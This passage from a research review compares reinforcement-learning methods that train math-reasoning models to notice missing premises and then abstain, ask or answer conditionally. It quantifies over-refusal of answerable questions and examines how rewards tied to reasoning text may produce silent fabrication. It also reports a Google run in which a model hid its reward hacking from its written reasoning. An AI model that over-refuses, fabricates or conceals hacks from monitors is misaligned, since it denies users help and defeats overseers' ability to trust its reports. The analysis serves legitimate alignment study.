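| Untrained | 45.3 / 18.6 / 41.1 | 2,606 | 52.9 / 21.1 / 40.0 | 2,839 |
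| Untrained, prompted to check first | 56.5 / 52.7 / 93.3 | 715 | 72.8 / 65.8 / 90.4 | 960 |
| GRPO only | 64.7 / 52.7 / 81.4 | 1,765 | 69.4 / 63.6 / 91.7 | 1,200 |
| Warm-up, GRPO and length reward, no verdict | 67.9 / 61.1 / 90.0 | 800 | 78.0 / 69.2 / 88.7 | 437 |
| JTS without the length reward | 80.5 / 79.7 / 99.1 | 522 | 70.3 / 67.7 / 96.4 | 694 |
| JTS | 88.7 / 88.5 / 99.8 | 349 | 72.9 / 72.4 / 99.3 | 343 |

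Gu and colleagues report a detection rate of 77.8% in their text but 69.4% in their tables for Qwen trained with GRPO only. The 69.4% figure is consistent with the other two numbers in that row.

JTS almost completely closed the gap between detection and abstention in both models, but it outperformed the prompt for different reasons in each. In Qwen, JTS detected missing information about as often as the prompted model (72.9% against 72.8%), so almost all of its 6.6-point gain in abstention came from abstaining more often after detection. In the DeepSeek model, detection rose by 32 points. That rise alone would have lifted abstention from 52.7% to about 83% if the model had abstained after detection at the same rate as the prompted model.

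The format partly explains why the rate of abstention given detection is near 100%, because the verdict itself counts as a detection and the model gets a lower reward if it contradicts its verdict. Most of the remaining errors are wrong verdicts. The DeepSeek model still answered 11.5% of the questions with missing information, and Qwen answered 27.6%.

The version trained with supervised warm-up, GRPO and the length reward, but without a verdict before solving, helps show what the verdict block contributes. With the DeepSeek model, this version abstained on 61.1% of the questions, 27 points below JTS. With Qwen, it detected missing information more often than JTS did and abstained only 3 points less. Gu and colleagues trained each version once, so the 3-point difference could be chance variation between runs.

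The same caution applies to the length reward. Adding it to JTS raised abstention by 9 points in the DeepSeek model and 5 in Qwen, and shortened responses by 33% and 51%. It is harder to tell whether the reward itself improves abstention, since it never applies to a response that abstains correctly. The comparison with GRPO only is also uncertain, because the main text describes that baseline as using the task reward alone, but according to the appendix it included a small length reward.

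Gu and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about each next token, using entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On questions with missing information, average entropy was 0.36 for the base model, 0.39 after GRPO only and 0.63 after JTS. They interpret this as a sign that JTS preserves uncertainty about the missing premise. However, entropy would probably be higher in any model that wrote abstentions like those from JTS, because they are mostly prose about what is missing, which could be worded in many ways. The base model's responses are mostly calculations, in which each step is easy to predict from the last.

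### The cost on complete questions

After JTS training, the DeepSeek model answered 92.4% of the complete questions and Qwen answered 94.7%, while both untrained models answered all of them. Much of this drop comes from the warm-up. With the warm-up alone, the DeepSeek model answered only 88.9% and Qwen 76.8%. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO but no length reward raised these figures to 94.1% and 95.9%, and including the length reward lowered them slightly.

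With JTS, the reported correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8% in the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% in Qwen. This rate seems to exclude questions the model declined to answer. If so, the models with JTS correctly answered about 80% and 88% of all complete questions, and the losses are about 12 and 9 points rather than 5 and 4.

Gu and colleagues argue that the shorter responses partly make up for this. Responses to complete questions shrank from 1,687 to 845 tokens in the DeepSeek model and from 2,659 to 810 in Qwen, so the models produced more correct answers per token. Correct answers per token is a poor guide for users, because a model could score higher by giving brief answers that are often wrong.

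The next table uses each version's measured rates to estimate its correct abstentions and over-refusals, again assuming that 20 of every 1,000 requests lack a premise.

| Version | DeepSeek, correct | DeepSeek, over-refusals | Qwen, correct | Qwen, over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompted to check first | 11 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| GRPO only | 11 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Warm-up, GRPO and length reward, no verdict | 12 | 23 | 14 | 16 |
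| JTS without the length reward | 16 | 58 | 14 | 40 |
| JTS | 18 | 74 | 14 | 52 |

With JTS, four out of five abstentions by the DeepSeek model would be on questions it should have answered. Compared with the prompt, JTS would prevent about 7 more fabricated answers per 1,000 requests and cause about 71 more refusals. A fabricated answer would have to do about ten times as much harm as a needless refusal to justify the change. For Qwen, JTS would prevent only about one more fabricated answer and cause 40 more refusals, so a fabricated answer would have to do about 30 times as much harm.

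Gu and colleagues argue that a fabricated answer can do much more harm than a refusal in medicine, where questions also tend to leave out more information. If fabricating an answer and refusing an answerable question are equally harmful, JTS is better than the prompt for the DeepSeek model only when more than 17% of requests lack a premise, and for Qwen only when more than 38% do. These estimates use over-refusal rates averaged across subjects, and the rate for math alone could be quite different.

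Reinforcement learning on missing-premise problems doesn't seem to harm the models' ability to solve hard problems. Gu and colleagues gave the models trained only with GRPO eight attempts at each of 450 Omni-Math problems. The share solved at least once rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen (two more problems) and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the DeepSeek model (five more). Qwen's responses shrank from about 44,000 tokens to 34,800. A judge counted 40% fewer unproductive second thoughts in Qwen's solutions and 28% fewer in the DeepSeek model's.

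The models can abstain on some attempts and still get credit for solving the problem, so this test could miss an increase in over-refusal. The researchers also didn't test JTS on these problems.

### A reward for stopping after the first mention

Tsvilodub and colleagues don't require a verdict at the start. Their reward, SURE (short for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), leaves the model free to reason in its own way but lowers its reward for continuing after it has mentioned missing information:

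r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The fraction is the share of the trace after that sentence.

Suppose a model first notes in sentence 10 that the number of pizza slices is missing, and later abstains. If the trace is 40 sentences long, three quarters of it comes after the mention, and the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the model stops after 12 sentences, the reward is 1 − 0.083 = 0.917.

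To find k, the researchers use the language model that labeled sentences in the untrained models' traces. They give it only the first 1,000 tokens to save computing time. If it finds no mention of missing information there, the penalty is zero.

A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention. With k = 30 and n = 40, an abstention earns 0.875 even though the trace is no shorter. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that traces became shorter, while the first mention stayed in about the same place in the three 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model.

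The same penalty applies to answerable questions. A careful model might write that the text doesn't give Bill's share, work it out from other facts, and answer correctly, yet receive a lower reward than a model that never raised the question. The penalty discourages some false claims that a value is missing, but it also discourages a model from openly considering whether a value is missing or only needs to be derived.

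### Comparison with simpler rewards

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with GRPO on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, about 60% of them unanswerable. All the prompts warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop as soon as it noticed. They compared SURE with two other rewards:

- Accuracy only: the reward is acc.
- Length penalty: the reward is acc minus 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200, or beyond the first 512 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A correct response with a trace of 4,096 tokens earns about 0.61 in a smaller model.

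The table gives averages over the four models. Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |
| Length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |

SURE shortened traces by 53% on unanswerable questions and 35% on answerable ones, and it reduced accuracy only slightly more than the accuracy-only reward did. The length penalty shortened traces by about three quarters on both kinds of question but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The length penalty reduces the reward for every token beyond the minimum, including tokens needed to solve a hard problem, whereas SURE penalizes length only when the trace mentions missing information.

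The length penalty might have done better with other settings. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried four values for the number of free tokens on Qwen3-4B and compared two of them on Phi-4-mini. They then used 200 free tokens for all the smaller models, although another value was better for Qwen.

Models trained with SURE could still reason at length when asked to. A prompt calling the task very important and asking for detailed reasoning added 354 tokens to their traces on unanswerable questions and 134 on answerable ones. The same prompt added only 103 and 91 tokens for models trained with the length penalty.

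The evidence that SURE improves abstention is less clear. Tsvilodub and colleagues report an average gain of 14.7% in their abstract but 0.175, or 17.5 points, in their results, and don't explain the difference. All three rewards improved abstention, and SURE was often not the best of them. The next table gives the percentage of unanswerable grade-school math problems on which the model abstained, followed by its accuracy on answerable ones, also in percent.

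| Model | SURE | Accuracy only | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 79.2 / 72.9 | 69.1 / 75.2 | 71.1 / 72.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 61.1 / 71.8 | 71.8 / 73.8 | 66.0 / 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.6 / 76.2 | 72.8 / 76.8 | 87.2 / 62.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.0 / 70.6 | 69.8 / 78.6 | 69.2 / 68.2 |
| Average | 69.0 / 72.9 | 70.9 / 76.1 | 73.4 / 69.1 |

On average, the accuracy-only models were slightly better than the SURE models at both abstaining and answering. SURE's advantage on these problems was shorter traces, but it took more computing time to train in every case (356 GPU-hours against 302 for Phi-4-mini), partly because a judge has to read the traces.

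Longer training with SURE may also have been harmful. Versions of the three smaller models saved partway through training solved 92% to 95% of the answerable problems in this test, while the final versions solved only 72% to 76%. Over the same period, abstention rose by 5 points in two of the models but fell by 4 points in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was therefore better on both measures after 20 steps than at the end of training, after 200. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that abstention needed more training to stabilize, but don't explain why accuracy fell by 19 to 21 points.

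### Comparison with a midway warning

In an appendix, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with the method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which inserts a warning into the trace when a probe predicts the question is unanswerable. They trained new probes for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 2,000 questions and tested both methods on 1,000 others from the same collection.

| Version | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Over-refusal |
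|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.4% | not reported |
| Probe and warning | 79.2% | 33.3% |
| SURE | 83.4% | 18.4% |

The probe and warning didn't improve abstention, whereas in Liu and colleagues' tests they raised it by 5 to 53 points. One likely reason is that the untrained model already abstained on 79.4% of the questions, because its prompt told it to stop and abstain if it found a gap. In the earlier tests, gains were also small for models that started near 80%. The questions also differed from those in the earlier tests. Many came from AbstentionBench, which includes subjective questions and ones with no known answer, so a warning about missing values would not always fit.

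Both methods have high over-refusal rates. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were incomplete, SURE would correctly abstain on about 17 of them and wrongly refuse about 180 complete ones, while the probe and warning would correctly abstain on about 16 and wrongly refuse about 326. Without the untrained model's over-refusal rate, we can't tell how much of the over-refusal comes from the prompt. The comparison somewhat favors SURE because the test questions resemble its training questions.

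### When a reward depends on what the trace says

SURE gives models a reason to keep quiet about missing information. Take four responses to the pizza problem:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 12, then abstains | 0.917 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40, then abstains | 0.625 |
| Never mentions the gap and fabricates an answer | 0.5 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40, then fabricates an answer | 0.125 |

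Abstaining always earns more reward than fabricating a value, so a model that reliably abstains gains nothing by leaving the missing value unmentioned. But a model that often mentions the missing value and answers anyway can avoid the lowest reward either by learning to abstain or by no longer mentioning that the value is missing.

Which of these pays off sooner depends on how often a mention leads to abstention. Let s be that rate, and let e be the share of the trace that follows the mention. A response that mentions the gap earns 0.5 + 0.5s − 0.5e on average, and a silent fabrication earns 0.5. Mentioning the gap is therefore better only when

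s > e

If three quarters of the trace comes after the model mentions the gap, the model would have to abstain more than 75% of the time after a mention for mentioning the gap to bring more reward than silence. Gu and colleagues' untrained models abstained only about 40% of the time after a mention. At that rate, the average reward for a mention would be 0.325, compared with 0.5 for silence. The SURE experiments used a prompt that told models to abstain, and Qwen3-4B abstained on 79.4% of unanswerable questions before training, so a mention probably brought it slightly more reward than silence from the start. Using SURE without such a prompt might give a different result.

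The judge's instructions also let a model avoid the penalty by assuming a value without saying that the problem left it out. A sentence counts as a mention only if it says that something is missing, so "The number of slices isn't given, so assume 12" counts, but "assume the pizza has 12 slices" does not.

A training accident at Google shows that this kind of pressure can change what a model writes without fixing its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, which was small and not part of any production model.

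*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that, over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

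The comparison with SURE holds only partly. Both penalties depend on what a model writes, so a model can avoid either one by leaving something out. But in Google's run, a model that hid a successful hack could keep its benefit. Under SURE, a silent fabrication still scores zero for accuracy, because the training data records which questions are unanswerable. SURE also gives the model a better option than omission, since stopping soon after the mention removes most of the penalty. Google's result is a reason to check for silent fabrication after SURE training, but it doesn't show that any occurred.

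The most useful figure for that check is the share of fabricated answers whose traces never mention missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't report it, and readers can't calculate it from the position of the first mention, because these traces have no first mention.

JTS's consistency reward creates a similar incentive. A model that writes "unanswerable" and then fabricates an answer gets a reward of about 1, while one that writes "answerable" and fabricates the same answer gets about 2. The table uses Gu and colleagues' figures to estimate how often questions with missing information ended in an answer, with separate percentages for responses that mentioned the gap and those that didn't. The estimate again assumes that every response that abstained also mentioned the gap.

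| Model | Mentioned, then answered | Answered without a mention | Silent share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 26.7 | 54.7 | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, JTS | 0.2 | 11.3 | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 31.8 | 47.1 | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, JTS | 0.5 | 27.1 | 98% |

Silent answers became less common in absolute terms, unlike the silent hacks in Google's run. So JTS didn't simply teach the models to leave out mentions of missing information. It may still have suppressed some of these mentions in Qwen, where the version trained without a verdict mentioned missing information 5 points more often than the JTS version.

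In nearly all the fabrications that remain after JTS training, the model expresses no doubt in writing. Monitors that read only the text, such as Xie and colleagues' phrase counter or SOMA, would therefore have almost nothing to detect. A second safeguard would have to work without relying on the model's stated doubts, for example by having another model check whether the problem is solvable.

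## Training experiments on asking and conditional answers

A model that abstains avoids giving a wrong number but leaves the problem unsolved. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, call this behavior passive because users still have to find and fix the gap themselves. If the model instead asks how many slices the pizza had, the user only has to type a number. A conditional answer such as 5N/12 − 2, where N is the number of slices, can make even that reply unnecessary, because a user who knows N can calculate the result.

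The advantage is smaller when an abstention comes with a reason, because a user who reads that the number of slices is missing knows what to add. Song and colleagues rewarded the reply "I don't know", which doesn't tell the user what to add.

Two methods from 2026 train models to do more than abstain. GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning), by Qiu and colleagues, rewards a model for stopping when a premise is missing and then solving the problem once it has the premise. Ask-Condition-Abstain RL, by Tong and colleagues, rewards a model more for asking a question or giving a conditional answer than for abstaining.

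### How GRIL works

Half of GRIL's training problems are complete and half lack a premise. The model has up to four turns on each problem, and software called the environment simulates the user. For each incomplete problem, the environment stores the sentence that the researchers deleted.

- If the model answers an incomplete problem, the environment replies that the answer is incorrect and tells it to try again.
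- If the model writes "insufficient information" on an incomplete problem, the environment supplies the deleted sentence and tells it to solve the problem.
- If the model writes "insufficient information" on a complete problem, the environment replies that nothing is missing and deducts 2 from the reward.

With base rewards of 1, the total for an incomplete problem is

R = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × S

where n is the number of turns the model used before it stopped, and S is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that never stops gets nothing. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1.

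Suppose the original pizza problem gave 24 slices. In the first turn, the model assumes 12 slices and answers 3, and the environment rejects the answer. In the second turn, the model notes that the number of slices is missing and writes "insufficient information", so the environment supplies the sentence "The pizza has 24 slices." In the third turn, the model calculates 10 − 2 = 8. Its reward is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85. Writing "insufficient information" in the first turn would have earned 1, or 0.3 if the final answer was then wrong. Correctly guessing 24 slices would have earned nothing, because the environment rejects every answer to an incomplete problem.

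The halving applies to turns, not tokens, so a model isn't penalized for speculating at length before it stops in its first turn. Halving still seems to encourage brevity, as responses averaged 472 tokens in a run with it and 838 in a run without it. Detection was higher with halving (93.6% against 89.4%), but success was lower (61.7% against 65.9%). The difference in success may be due to chance. Success was 65.0% when 30% of the problems were incomplete, 60.1% at 40% and 62.2% at 50%, with no clear trend.

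In the conference version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues argue that these rewards make stopping the best action whenever a premise is missing. But the model doesn't know whether one is missing. Let p be the probability that it is. Trying an answer first costs the model 0.15 if a premise is missing, because the stopping reward is halved, while a needless stop costs 2. Stopping at once therefore pays only when

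0.15p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.93

Below that level of certainty, the model does better to answer and use the environment's feedback. In the published algorithm, any answer to a complete problem ends the episode, so an instruction to try again proves that a premise is missing. A real user who doesn't know the answer can't give that signal and would be left with a fabricated number. The trained models don't seem to depend heavily on the signal, since their detection rates stayed high when the researchers allowed fewer turns.

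### Results on the four models

Qiu and colleagues compared GRIL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dialogues that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same source data. In the table, success means that the model solves the incomplete problem after receiving the missing premise. Success and detection are percentages.

| Model | Success, untrained | Success, SFT | Success, GRIL | Detection, SFT | Detection, GRIL | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GRIL |
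|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shortened GSM8K problems* | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8 | 31.6 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 90.8 | 750 | 479 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6 | 62.7 | 73.5 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 575 | 448 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 832 | 1,269 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 704 | 376 |
| *Shortened MetaMATH problems* | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.2 | 31.1 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 88.2 | 999 | 581 |
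| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 750 | 624 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 1,003 | 1,616 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 90.3 | 95.2 | 874 | 502 |

GRIL had the highest success rate in every row, but its lead varied. Its success rate was nearly double that of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but less than 3 points higher on MetaMATH with Qwen3-1.7B. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GRIL beat prompting the model to check whether a problem is solvable by only 5.5 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MetaMATH.

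Supervised fine-tuning detected more missing premises than GRIL in two of the eight rows. In one of them, Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, GRIL's success rate was still almost 11 points higher. If every success followed a detection, the supervised fine-tuned model solved about 69% of the problems it flagged, and the GRIL model solved about 84% of those it flagged.

Qwen3-0.6B wrote 53% more tokens on the GSM8K problems and 61% more on the MetaMATH problems after GRIL than after supervised fine-tuning. Based on this model alone, Qiu and colleagues speculate that models below about a billion parameters need extra tokens to express what is missing and combine it with the rest of the problem.

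Better detection explains only part of the gain in success. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues gave models the missing premise whether or not they had stopped. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 37.3% of the problems it had flagged. After training, it solved 66.9%. If only its detection had improved, its success rate would have risen to about 34%, but it rose to 61.6%.

Some of this improvement may come from practice at math. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on complete GSM8K problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7%, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 77.1% to 83.7%. Both also improved on MATH 500. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for missing premises makes the models reason more carefully. However, GRIL also rewards correct answers to complete problems. Training only on complete problems might have produced the same gains, but they report no such run.

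After GRIL, the models rarely flagged complete problems as incomplete. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged 86.1% of the incomplete ones and Qwen2.5-3B flagged 88.6%. Based on the share of flags that were correct, the models wrongly flagged about 3.5% and 1.7% of the complete problems, respectively. If 20 of every 1,000 problems lacked a premise, the smaller model would flag about 17 problems correctly and 34 wrongly, and the larger model would flag about 18 correctly and 17 wrongly.

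GRIL also improved detection on the sets by Fan and colleagues, from 45% to 71.8% on GSM8K problems, from 49% to 88.7% on mismatched stories, and from 30% to 99% on formulas with undefined symbols. The share of the response that came after the first doubt fell from 0.63 to 0.27 on the stories, but only from 0.43 to 0.40 on the formulas.

### A user who always knows what is missing

GRIL's environment supplies the missing information regardless of what the model writes about the gap. The prompt tells the model to answer "insufficient information" and to state why in its reasoning, but not to ask a question. In one published example, the problem is to find the sum of the remainders when an integer is divided by 3 and by 5. The trained model writes that it needs the integer, and the environment replies that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15. That is enough to find the answer,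 3, but it isn't the integer itself. GRIL therefore trains a model to stop and to use new information, but hardly trains it to ask for the right information. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is "oracle-like" and that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the information.

The GRIL experiments included two less cooperative users, one of which mixed the missing premise with irrelevant conversation. In this test, GRIL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 12.8% to 47.2% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 51.4% to 69.7%. The untrained 1.5B model scored far lower in the main test, even though the replies there had no irrelevant conversation, so the baselines in this test probably had a prompt warning them about missing premises.

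The other user gave evasive replies such as "I don't know" or "Don't ask me". The problem can't be answered in that case, so success must mean ending without a fabricated value. The smaller model improved from 62.5% to 86.7%, while the larger one barely changed, from 89.1% to 89.5%. Neither test included a user who gives a wrong number or misunderstands the request.

Wang and colleagues had already trained models with a stricter simulated user in 2025. A language model plays the user and sees the original problem, but reveals only the information that the trained model asks for. If the problem doesn't contain that information, the simulated user replies "None". The trained model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.5 for asking when a premise is missing. It loses 0.5 for asking when no premise is missing.

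In one test problem, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos as Axel and 40 more gold pesos. Untrained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, asked whether gold and silver pesos had the same value. The user replied "No", so the model ignored the gold and answered 150. After training, it asked how many gold pesos Axel has. The user replied 80, which makes the total 350. Under GRIL's rules, both versions of the model would have received the missing number just for stopping.

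The table shows results, in percent, before and after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The incomplete problems are 1,368 altered GSM8K problems, and the two Qwen models had thinking mode on.

| Model | Asked, premise missing | Solved, premise missing | Asked needlessly | Accuracy, complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7 → 97.0 | 0.2 → 74.0 | 0.0 → 5.9 | 87.8 → 85.8 |
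| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 98.6 | 44.9 → 83.1 | 0.1 → 3.3 | 94.6 → 93.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.4 → 96.4 | 0.2 → 74.5 | 0.1 → 12.6 | 64.1 → 75.7 |

The trained models almost always asked a question when a premise was missing, but the share of problems they solved was 16 to 23 percentage points lower than the share they asked about. Ordinary calculation errors explain some of the difference, and poor questions probably explain some of the rest. When Wang and colleagues added irrelevant details to the problems, the models still asked a question about 92% to 93% of the time but solved only 41% to 48% of the problems. So a high rate of asking is weak evidence that a model asks useful questions.

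Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to ask questions while it reasons. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, how helpful a judge finds the questions, and how few the model asks. On math requests that a simulated user had made vague, the model reached 32.7% accuracy in an average of 1.80 turns. Without the reward for asking fewer questions, it averaged 2.63 turns. With only that reward and no credit for helpfulness, accuracy fell to 25.1%.

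Chen and colleagues also had eight people chat with the trained model and other models about missing-premise GSM8K problems, without knowing which model was which. The participants made about 500 comparisons. They preferred the trained model to the reasoning model it came from in 52% of comparisons and the original in 20%, with the rest ties. Against an instruction-tuned math model, they preferred the trained model in 35% of comparisons and the math model in 22%. The researchers report that participants marked down the math model for inventing default values. All eight participants belonged to the research group, so other users might judge differently.

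### How Ask-Condition-Abstain RL makes its problems

Tong and colleagues start from competition problems and use a language model to turn them into missing-premise problems:

1. The model splits a problem into background, conditions and question.
2. It solves the problem and draws the solution as a graph that links each condition to the results that depend on it. In a complete pizza problem, the 12 slices lead to Bill's 4 and Mark's 3, and these lead, together with Jenny's 2, to the 3 slices left.
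3. It picks a condition on the path to the answer and breaks it, for example by deleting a number, removing a relation or making an exact relation vague.
4. It rewrites the result as a fluent problem. A filter then discards problems with a faulty graph and problems that still have an answer.

The graph makes the model less likely to remove a number the answer doesn't depend on. It can't prevent every such error, because a language model draws the graph and can miss another route to the answer. Experts labeled 556 altered problems to test the filter, and 94.4% of those the filter marked unanswerable really were. At that rate, about 6,700 of the 120,000 training problems still have an answer.

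A judge model sorts each response to a missing-premise problem into one of five categories, which determines the reward:

| Behavior | Example for the pizza problem | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the premise | "How many slices did the pizza have?" | 1.0 |
| Conditional answer | "5N/12 − 2, where N is the number of slices" | 0.6 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to answer." | 0.3 |
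| Stated assumption | "Assuming a 12-slice pizza, 3 are left." | −0.3 |
| Silent fabrication | "3 slices are left." | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems lack a premise. On the rest, the model earns a reward for a correct answer. Tong and colleagues describe no penalty for a needless question. If such a question earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, a model with accuracy a does better to ask than to answer silently when

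p > (1 − p)a − p, or p > a / (2 + a)

For a model with 90% accuracy, the threshold is 0.31, compared with 0.47 under Song and colleagues' reward for "I don't know". The threshold is lower because the penalty for silent fabrication reduces the expected reward for guessing.

### Comparison with refusal training

The main comparison is with a model trained on the same problems but rewarded only for "I don't know" when a premise is missing. The 274 problems used to compute the Behavior Score come from the same pipeline, and three experts checked them. The table gives this score and the accuracy on complete problems, in percent.

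| Model and training | Behavior Score | GSM8K | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-8B* | | | | |
| Answer-only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
| Refusal | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |
| *Qwen3-14B* | | | | |
| Answer-only | 5.29 | 94.84 | 93.60 | 69.17 |
| Refusal | 49.43 | 89.72 | 91.20 | 67.28 |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | 57.20 | 90.60 | 92.80 | 69.58 |
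| *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* | | | | |
| Answer-only | 6.18 | 84.15 | 43.20 | 3.33 |
| Refusal | 51.29 | 83.28 | 39.00 | 4.28 |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | 53.56 | 81.43 | 41.60 | 4.17 |

Compared with answer-only training, the method lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and by up to 1.6 points on MATH 500. These drops were smaller than those from refusal training for both Qwen3 models, but larger for the Llama model on GSM8K. In two further tests on complete problems, Qwen3-8B trained with the method matched the answer-only version on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and scored 53.7 to the answer-only version's 56.0 on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems.

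The lead over refusal training on the Behavior Score is small for Qwen3-8B, at 3 points. An abstention scores 50 and a question 100, so changing about 16 of the 274 responses from abstentions to questions would produce that difference. The 8-point lead for Qwen3-14B is equivalent to about 43 such changes.

A model that always abstains would score 50, and so would one that asks half the time and silently fabricates the other half, so an average near 50 is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Results on the older UMWP and SUM problems suggest frequent abstention. When the prompt invited "I don't know", Qwen3-8B scored 91.3% for abstention on UMWP and 84.9% on SUM after Ask-Condition-Abstain training, compared with 95.2% and 91.2% after refusal training. When the prompt did not, its Behavior Scores were 51.50 and 46.91 after Ask-Condition-Abstain training, compared with 45.74 and 42.95 after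 refusal training.

Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers gradually became more common and replaced some of the abstentions. This may be because replacing a silent fabrication with an abstention raises the reward by 1.3, while replacing an abstention with a question adds only 0.7. The model also has to write some questions by chance before training can reinforce them.

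The share of missing-premise problems had a large effect. In shorter runs on 10,000 problems, Qwen3-8B's scores changed as follows:

| Problems with a missing premise | Behavior Score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Raising the share of incomplete problems in the training data from 30% to 50% added 9 points to the Behavior Score but lowered the score on each of the two math tests by 8 points. The full run with 30% reached nearly the same Behavior Score, 51.73, and kept GSM8K accuracy at 91.50%. More training with a moderate share of incomplete problems therefore seems better than raising the share.

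### A rubric that both trains and scores

The same five categories determine both the training reward and the Behavior Score. A model that learned perfectly from refusal training would score only 50 points, the value assigned to the behavior it teaches. If questions, conditional answers and abstentions all counted equally, refusal training might score highest.

People agreed with the judge's labels on about 98% of sampled GPT-5 responses and 95% of sampled responses from a large Qwen3 model. This agreement supports how the judge sorted responses into categories, but not the decision to rank asking a question above giving a conditional answer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the leads hold only under their rubric.

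Nobody answers these models' questions, because each response ends the episode. A model therefore gets the full reward for a question even if it couldn't use the reply. GRIL's models practice using a reply, but they don't have to ask for it properly. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the model has to ask a specific question and then solve the problem with the answer, but the set-up doesn't reward conditional answers. A response that gives 5N/12 − 2 and then asks for N would combine a conditional answer with a question, but Tong and colleagues' rubric puts each response in only one category.

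### When to state an assumption

Tong and colleagues' rubric scores an answer that states its assumption below a bare abstention, which isn't always what a user would want. One of their altered problems defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for positive integers n less than 10, and asks for 11. The definition no longer covers 11, so strictly speaking the problem has no answer. Most readers would extend the definition, giving [11] = 12 and [12] = 28, and answer 28. A model that does this and mentions the extension gets −0.3, while one that asks whether the definition applies to 11 gets 1.0.

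OpenAI's guidelines for its models allow both asking the user and answering under a stated assumption. OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such guidelines, quotes a more detailed rule, under which the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. A trivial question may waste the user's time, so stating an assumption that the user can correct may be better. If a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, the assistant should ask.

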